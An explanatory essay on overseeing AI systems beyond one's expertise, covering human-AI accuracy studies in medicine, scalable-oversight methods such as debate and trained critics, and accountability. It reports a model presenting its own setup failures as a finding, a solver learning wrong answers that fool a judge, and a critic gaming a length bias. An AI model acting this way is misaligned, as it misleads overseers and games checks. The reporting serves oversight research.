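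| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pooled results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence did not reliably change how well people and AI performed together. The experiments varied widely, and many used tasks unlike real work. They also predate current models, which are more accurate, so AI may now outperform people on more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews but not the birds.

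Professional radiologists had similar difficulty. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, the latest version of a 2023 working paper), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

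Agarwal and colleagues trace this result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. That mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A faint shadow that leads a radiologist to suspect pneumonia will often lead the AI to predict it too, so a matching AI prediction is weaker confirmation than a matching blood test would be.

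Subject training can make people more willing to reject advice without making them better at judging it. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Everyone judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which depends partly on whether it credits the student's effort or just says "good job". GPT-4 gave advice that was right 80% of the time. The figures with AI are averages over four ways of presenting that advice.

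| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the advice was right | 18% | 11% |
| Wrong when the advice was wrong | 70% | 80% |

Compared with the non-tutors, the tutors gained about 2 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting more wrong advice, but lost nearly 6 by rejecting more right advice, which was four times as common as wrong advice. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted all the advice.

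The study is a weak test of deep expertise. The tutors were 22 on average, and without AI they were no more accurate than the other participants. Everyone also took a short lesson on effective praise beforehand, which may have removed much of the tutors' advantage.

Experience helped more in a trial with pathologists, but the system was also much more accurate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI model's answer and once without. The pathologists' accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. The four senior pathologists gained less than the four junior ones because they started from a higher level. But the model alone was right 97.7% of the time, and the best pathologist reached 96.5% with its help.

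In the published counts, pathologists overrode the model's answer 371 times. The model had been right in 344 of those diagnoses, the pathologist was right in 26, and both were wrong in one. Accepting every answer would therefore have avoided 344 errors and added 26. The pathologists also accepted 93 of the model's 120 wrong answers.

All eight worked at one hospital, and one of the four tasks used only cases that pathologists had found uncertain, which probably favoured the model. Even so, the gap between 344 and 26 is too large to dismiss, and for these tasks it is evidence against letting a single expert override the system.

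### When the doctor and the system make the same mistakes

The figure of 980 correct answers in the arithmetic example depends on the overseer's errors being independent of the system's, but in some of these experiments the errors overlapped. In the tutoring study, participants without AI advice were wrong on about 24% of the items GPT-4 got right and about 53% of the items it got wrong.

The overlap was greater in the lung trial. Without help, the pathologists were right 83.2% of the time overall but in only 34 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong. Picking the right answer whenever either the model or the unaided pathologist had it would have given an accuracy of 98.4%, less than a point above the model alone, so better judgement about when to override the model could have added very little.

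Other evidence is more favourable to combining people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different errors that cancelled out.

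A hospital can use a less accurate doctor's opinion without letting that doctor overrule the system. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose it sends the 260 disagreements to a second doctor, who is also right 80% of the time and doesn't see the earlier answers. If this doctor's errors are independent too, they will choose the right answer in 208 of those cases, bringing the total correct to 928. That is 28 more than the system gets right alone, although both doctors are less accurate than the system. But if the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes, the gain shrinks and can become a loss. If they always gave the same answers, the total would fall to 800.

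### What the expert knows and the system doesn't

An expert is most useful when they have information that the system lacks. The radiologists who read chest X-rays improved when they saw the patient's clinical history, including laboratory results and the reason for the X-ray. The AI had only the image. A fever or a high white blood cell count, neither of which shows on an X-ray, can help a radiologist decide whether a shadow is pneumonia.

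The lung model had a similar gap. Guo and colleagues used it in routine patients to predict, from images of the original tumour, whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none, often because the tumour looked aggressive. A pathologist who can examine the nodes doesn't have to guess from the tumour. A hospital that knew only the model's 97.7% accuracy on other tasks might wrongly tell that pathologist to defer to the model.

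*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes child welfare workers who saw an algorithm's risk score when screening reports of possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases. One likely reason is that they also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child. This doesn't show that the workers were more accurate than a working version of the algorithm.

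An overseer's information advantage may be temporary. If a hospital also gives the AI the clinical history, the radiologist may no longer have any information that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues point out that practical and privacy problems make it hard for developers to obtain such records for training. Some information will also reach the system only if a person collects it, for example by asking a patient why they stopped taking their tablets.

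### Standards that benchmarks miss

Someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer before a system can be called more accurate than an expert. For the chest X-rays, the correct answer was the average judgement of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. For the tutoring study, two experienced tutors and a learning scientist decided which praise was effective. Experts can therefore be necessary for measuring a system's accuracy even if they make its individual answers worse.

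The research group Epoch AI tests models against the standard it applies to its own staff. In its October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. It counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes.

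In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. To spot the error, an overseer has to know how such experiments work and ask why so many answers are missing. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too cluttered for readers to see its point.

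Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard either. Two of the six lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a top benchmark score didn't guarantee work that Epoch would accept.

These tests cover one organisation's work, which is judged partly on a house style that another employer might not care about. Tasks can also stop needing review one at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

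### Reviewing only selected cases

If experts help with some cases and do harm in others, an organisation can try to send them only the cases where they help. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide chest X-rays between radiologists and AI, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. More cases would go to radiologists with AI help if they learned to weigh the AI's predictions properly.

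There is little direct evidence about dividing the work in this way. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination did better on average than the better of the two alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The simplest rule is to review cases where the system's confidence is low. In the lung trial, all the model's errors fell among the 242 cases where its confidence was lowest. But finding the errors isn't enough if the reviewer does worse than the model on those cases. The model was right on 93.8% of them, while pathologists were right on 77.0% without its help and 87.0% with it. The table combines these figures, assuming that pathologists would do equally well if they saw only the low-confidence cases.

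| Who decides | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Pathologists without the model | 83.2% |
| Pathologists with the model, every case | 91.7% |
| Pathologists with the model on the 242 uncertain cases, model alone on the rest | 95.2% |
| Model alone | 97.7% |

Selective review does better than full review here because it prevents pathologists from changing right answers in the other 416 cases, but it still does worse than no review. To beat the model, the hospital would need new information about the uncertain cases, such as another laboratory stain or independent opinions from several pathologists. Guo and colleagues sorted the cases by confidence after the trial, so with other patients, the model may make errors even in the cases where it is confident.

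The researchers tested a more cautious form of selection on patients in routine care. A pathologist would still sign every report, but a confident finding of cancer would skip the usual second review. This would have spared 68.8% of biopsies and 83.0% of frozen sections (samples that pathologists examine during surgery) from a second review. The confident findings were all correct for biopsies and 99.1% correct for frozen sections. The researchers fixed the required precision in advance but chose the confidence cutoffs using the same patients, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

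A much larger trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026), tested selection in practice with about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

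This is strong evidence that a hospital can reduce expert review without finding fewer cancers. It doesn't show whether the remaining review improves on the AI, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone.

If experts review only the cases where the system has low confidence, they miss its confident mistakes. A new scanner, for example, could cause errors without lowering the system's confidence. A hospital can guard against this by having experts read a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the system's answers. If 2% of those answers are wrong and the experts recognise every error, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50, and about a 95% chance in a sample of 150. The experts don't have to be more accurate than the system on every case, but the hospital needs a reliable way to settle disagreements between them and the system,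 such as a further test or a panel.

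## Ways to oversee work beyond one's own expertise

A panel of specialists can settle a disagreement with an AI system only if specialists are available. The hospital manager with the report on discharge checklists may have no statistician to ask, and still has to decide whether to act on the report. People had this problem long before AI, because everyone depends on doctors, engineers and accountants whose work they can't check.

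The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without first becoming an expert. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman disagrees. A patient who doesn't know a cardiologist's reasons for recommending a drug can still have good grounds for thinking that the cardiologist has reasons.

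### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice might judge experts by their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how others in the field rate them, any signs of bias, and their past record. All five have counterparts for an AI system, but some are much more useful than others.

Experts' arguments are the hardest evidence for a novice to use, because a novice can seldom tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some sign that the first has more expertise. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, since a practised debater or a coached witness can give them too. Language models write fluently about almost everything, so a novice learns next to nothing from the fluency of a reply.

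Agreement helps only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. To see how much independence matters, suppose a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question and is right 80% of the time. Both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. A second chatbot, also right 80% of the time, then gives the same answer. The odds that they are right are

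odds = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (chance the second agrees when the first is right ÷ chance it agrees when the first is wrong)

| Second chatbot | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Shares many of its errors | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Makes independent errors | 80% | 20% | 94% |

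A novice usually doesn't know which row applies. Language models learn from much of the same text, so it is risky to assume they are independent. The economist Christian Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", according to MIT Sloan. *When we cannot keep up with verification*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, explains that two systems that share the same assumptions reinforce the same errors.

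In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions doesn't always hold. One possible exception is a follower who chose carefully whom to follow. For example, if a hospital pharmacist tests five chatbots and then copies every answer from one of them, the pharmacist's agreement is still some evidence in that chatbot's favour.

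Ratings of people by others in their field include degrees and professional licences. The closest equivalents for AI are benchmark scores and specialists' evaluations. These are less informative than a licence because skills that usually go together in a person may not in a model. The two models that led Epoch AI's benchmark index still failed its tests of realistic work.

Bias is often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company that sells an AI system similarly has an interest in how the system performs and in what the public hears about its performance. Training can also add bias, because a model trained on human approval can learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

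That leaves the past record, which Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence. Goldman argues that novices can judge this record, even if they couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because some answers become easy to check later. In 2000 it took an astronomer to work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and check. For the same reason, a clerk can count the bleeds that a CT tool missed.

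An AI system's track record can be much more informative than a person's, because a hospital can test the system on thousands of old cases with known outcomes. But that record covers only one version of the system and one range of cases. A tool that was right on 95% of adults' scans may do badly on children's, and a novice may not know which differences between patients matter.

### Novices with an AI assistant

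AI researchers work on a more ambitious version of the problem, called scalable oversight. Its methods aim to let people supervise AI work that they couldn't judge unaided. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such methods that became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where a model knows more than the participants but experts know the right answers. The participants use the method being tested to work with the model, without help from the experts. The researchers then compare the participants' answers with the experts'. If the method brings the participants up to the experts' standard, there is some reason to hope it will also work on questions that no expert can answer.

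In an early version that Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the success may be less encouraging than it looked, because many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

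Novices can do well by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a novice faces 100 questions with two options each, knows 20 of the answers and would have to guess the others. Alone, the novice gets about 60 right, and a model that is right 75% of the time gets 75. If the novice answers the 20 and copies the model on the other 80, the total is 20 + 60 = 80, which is better than either gets alone, even though the novice hasn't checked any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 96, only one more than the model gets alone.

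Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions they expected few participants to be able to answer, on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. In one experiment, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems, three of which it had answered correctly beforehand. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. By the published figures, they also answered incorrectly in about 18% of the cases where it had been right.

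In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone was again right 75% of the time. The research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

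Recchia and colleagues didn't test a group of experts, so it is hard to say how far these novices were from expert performance. The freelancers scored about 26 points below the expert-verified answer key, but an expert who had never seen the questions would also miss some, so the real gap is probably smaller. Current models are also far more capable than the two used in the study.

### Debate between models

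In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The method works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. It also relies on people often being able to confirm a fault once someone has pointed it out.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. They assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%.

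Early results on debate were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates didn't help judges in 2022, and that debate beat consultancy in a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), this worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while a stronger single consultant made them less accurate.

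When a debate is about a text hidden from the judge, the judge's job is easier than it often is in practice, because a debater can quote the passage that proves the other side wrong. There may be no such passage when a manager wants to know whether a statistical method is sound.

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were members of the public, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

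| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two models debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two models debate, judges vote in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Two models debate, confident judges' votes count for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point rise after a debate is statistically significant, but the judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had only made them drop their false beliefs and guess, their score would have risen to about 50%, which would account for more than half of the gain. The final score of 57.6% is still far too low to rely on such a judge for an important decision.

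Groups of judges did better, and so did the most confident judges. Of the roughly 28% of judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate, 75% were right. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve the judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues recruited only non-experts, so the experiment doesn't measure the remaining gap between the judges and experts.

AI judges can be more accurate than human ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges identified the truth 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 78.5% for the best AI judges, which role-played people with particular backgrounds. But debate doesn't reliably make an AI judge more accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

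### Training a critic

An AI critic points out flaws in one piece of work and doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied training a model and its critic together. The model solves a mathematics problem, and a second copy of it writes a short critique. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and decides eight times whether the solution is right. If the judge accepts the solution six times out of eight, the solver earns 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. Both copies learn from their scores, but the judge doesn't change.

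Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers.

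The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time. Limiting them to at most 150 words fixed this, but also stopped critics from fully explaining complicated faults.

This is good evidence that a weak supervisor with help can keep some control over a stronger model. It is weaker evidence about people, because the judge was itself a language model and mathematics has answers that researchers can check. A manager reading an AI critique of a statistical report might be swayed by different things, such as technical vocabulary.

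### When no single expert knows enough

Some questions are too broad for any one specialist. A patient's symptoms might come from the heart, lungs, nerves, gut or kidneys, and a cardiologist may be able to rule out only the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

A simple case shows how it works. Suppose each of 1,000 patients has a problem in exactly one of those five areas, and a randomly chosen specialist from one of the other four areas rules out their own field. If the AI system's answer is wrong, it has a one-in-four chance of being the answer that the specialist rules out. So

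error rate = 4 × share of AI answers that specialists rule out

If specialists rule out 50 of the 1,000 answers, the estimated error rate is 4 × 5% = 20%. The hospital has found 50 wrong answers, and there are probably about 150 more that it can't identify. The calculation assumes that the specialists make no mistakes and that patients are assigned at random, so a hospital that sent every chest complaint to a cardiologist would get a misleading figure.

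### Records of similar cases

A system's overall accuracy is of limited use to someone deciding whether to trust one answer. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested more specific information with 272 people recruited online. Participants saw facts about a real Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and decided whether that person earned more than $80,000. Four groups also saw a prediction from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of these groups were also shown how often the AI had been right about similar people.

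To produce that record, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to group people by how well the AI predicted their incomes. They chose the test cases so that a poor record for similar people gave warning of half of the AI's errors, while a good record gave false reassurance about the other half. They chose cases in the same way for the group that saw the AI's confidence in each prediction.

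| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following wrong advice after false reassurance | Odds of following wrong advice after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and record on similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

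The odds are relative to the group that saw only the prediction. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy made no reliable difference to people's scores. Both kinds of case-by-case information did, and the groups that saw them scored slightly more than the 80% they would have got by always following the AI. People rejected more wrong advice when this information was a warning, but accepted more wrong advice when it was falsely reassuring.

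In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), several of the same researchers recommend records of similar cases for doctors who use AI, and call these records especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures give that claim little support. In those cases, people who saw the record were more likely to accept the wrong prediction than people who saw no extra information. They accepted it slightly less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

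Guessing incomes is also very different from treating patients. Behzad and colleagues chose the task partly because it needs no expert knowledge. Unlike most doctors, participants quickly found out whether each decision was right, which gave them a chance to learn how much to trust the information.

Another option is to describe in words where a system tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), the effect varied by task. On one task, people became more accurate mainly because they relied more on the AI in cases that the descriptions didn't cover. Knowing where a system fails can apparently lead people to trust it more elsewhere, which is useful if the list of failures is complete.

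### Questioning the answer and asking someone else

People can sometimes expose an error by questioning the system. Recchia and colleagues gave the participants who talked to GPT-3.5 tactics that Bowman and colleagues had thought helpful. Participants could ask for specific facts before an overall answer, or ask about each possible answer in a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. In 40 of the 72 cases where people overcame a wrong answer, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time.

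Seeing GPT-3.5 argue for each option also made participants more accurate when its original answer was wrong, though it did not reliably raise their overall scores. Both tactics depend on the model being inconsistent, so they would fail against a model that made the same mistake every time or one that deceived people competently.

People discover other assumptions only when they try to use the work. In *The Verification Problem*, a developer describes having two AI agents rebuild part of a product. The code passed every automated test, but the developer then went through the product by hand and found that a new customer without a subscription couldn't sign up. Finding the fault required knowing what a new customer would try to do, but not reading any code. The developer also points out that polished work used to be a reasonable sign of care because polish took effort, and that AI can now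 produce it with almost no effort.

The hospital manager could do something similar by asking the system which patients it compared and what would have to be true for the comparison to be fair. If the system answers that the two groups must have been equally ill, the manager can ask the ward nurse whether they were, and the nurse knows that frail patients often missed the checklist. This takes less work than having a statistician review the whole report. But it works only if the system lists the assumption that matters, and the manager can't be sure that it has.

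If the manager consults a statistician, it is better to send the data and the question first and the AI's conclusion later, so that the statistician's opinion is independent.

### What the model can contribute

An AI's predictions can be easier to oversee when they come with estimates of their uncertainty. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people were more accurate with an AI's predictions than alone, and slightly more accurate still when they also saw how uncertain the predictions were. Their confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy better.

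A later test had less clear results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's answers to visual puzzles and found that no form of extra information reliably improved accuracy over showing the answer alone. People who saw the probability behind each answer recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors and agreed with 75.8% of its right answers. Those who saw a written explanation instead recovered from 16.2% of errors and agreed with 84.2% of right answers, but these differences were not statistically significant.

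The pattern fits other evidence that explanations tend to persuade people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation. Explanations written to be highly persuasive didn't increase this further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

It may be better for a model to show the evidence it used. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more tended to report relying on it more. The correlations were small, and distrust of the AI may have led people to use the evidence. Evidence can also mislead. In the dermatology trial, physicians thought a cited passage supported a wrong answer.

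Models can also produce work in a form that is easier to inspect, such as a proof that a computer can check. Visual tools can help people review large amounts of text. In a controlled study in *ExCritique* (2026), people found more flawed AI explanations with an interactive display than with a simpler tool, even in a short session. In the web-browsing study, listing an agent's assumptions helped people search for errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

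Finally, a model can tell the user when a question needs an expert. This is useful only if the model recommends an expert more often when its answer is wrong than when it is right. A chatbot that ends every reply with advice to see a doctor doesn't help the user decide which answers to check with one.

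## Why accountability takes more than prompting skill

Track records, AI critics and careful questions can give a hospital manager good grounds for trusting an AI system. But if a decision based on its advice harms a patient, a person must be answerable for it, meaning able and obliged to give reasons for the decision to the people it affects.

Suppose a hospital lets a clerk decide which patients with headaches can go home, on the advice of a chatbot that reads their scans and notes. The clerk has no medical training but is very good at prompting. The chatbot misses a bleed, the patient goes home and suffers brain damage, and the family asks the clerk why the patient was sent home.

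### The argument

The argument against giving the clerk this job has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person is fully accountable for a decision only if they can give reasons for it, had a real chance to prevent the harm, and knew or could have known that it might happen.
2. In specialised work, each of these conditions takes some grasp of the subject.
3. Prompting skill doesn't include a grasp of the subject.
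4. So a person with nothing but prompting skill can't be fully accountable for specialised work.

The clerk can tell the family that the chatbot advised sending the patient home, but the family wants to know why that seemed right for this patient. The clerk could ask the chatbot for its reasons and read them out. But if the patient's daughter asks why a sudden headache in someone taking blood thinners wasn't a warning sign, the clerk has to ask the chatbot again, and can't tell whether its new answer is any better than the last.

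The software had an override button, so the clerk could have kept the patient in, but the clerk had no way of telling which patients needed to stay. The experiments showed that doctors also miss many wrong AI answers, but their training at least gives them something to compare the answers with.

AI literacy helps a little with the last condition, because a clerk who knows that chatbots make mistakes has some warning that harm is possible. But to know that this patient was in danger, the clerk would have had to know what the headache and the tablets could mean together.

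The second premise doesn't always hold, because some harms are obvious to anyone. If the chatbot sent home an unconscious patient, the clerk could be fully accountable for going along with it. The third premise doesn't rule out learning. A clerk who spent a year asking a chatbot good questions about bleeding in the brain might learn a lot about it, but that would still be subject knowledge.

### When a person in the loop has no control

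Philosophers have worked out similar conditions for autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person "in the loop" isn't necessarily in control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects what happens but has no information to base a decision on. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

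One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To recognise that a system is responding to the wrong features, a person has to know which ones should matter.

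The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well, because nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. In their example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that military commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it.

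Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have been unable to control the car, but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty, and to designers, who should make that check reasonably easy. By the same reasoning, the clerk may be less to blame for the missed bleed than for accepting the job, and the manager who assigned it may be more to blame than either the clerk or the chatbot's programmers.

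This theory supports only part of the argument about the clerk. A designer could satisfy the tracing condition, so the theory doesn't require the overseer to be an expert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write about understanding the system and its effects, not about knowing a subject such as medicine. But someone would probably need to know some medicine to understand the effects of a missed bleed.

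### Moral crumple zones

A person who has responsibility without control may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that the accident was due mainly to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known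 for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident and kept the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the angle of the wings was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, but Elish notes that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, though not yet on this aircraft.

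US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

Elish expected self-driving cars to create more moral crumple zones. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

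Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became public.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea about how the public assigns blame, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that expertise alone doesn't give someone a real chance to prevent harm. The Flight 447 pilots were trained professionals, and the Three Mile Island operators were hindered more by the lack of an accurate reading than by gaps in their knowledge of reactors. An expert with poor information and only a few minutes to act can end up in the clerk's position.

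### Managers, insurers and shared responsibility

Managers are often accountable for specialists whose work they couldn't do. A hospital's chief executive is responsible for its surgery without being able to operate, so requiring the clerk to understand scans may seem unfair.

A hospital's chief executive answers for hiring qualified surgeons, giving them enough staff and acting on complaints, all of which an executive can understand. If a family asks why a surgeon removed one part of an organ and not another, the executive can call in the surgeon to answer for it. If a chatbot made that decision, the executive could still answer for having chosen and tested the chatbot, but would have nobody to call in. The chatbot could explain the decision, perhaps correctly, but it couldn't lose a licence over it. Managers can delegate decisions they don't understand partly because the specialists who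 make them are accountable too.

Even if patients would rather have an accurate decision than one that somebody can explain, that doesn't make the clerk accountable for the system's answers. Their preference may justify using an accurate system, or even doing without an overseer.

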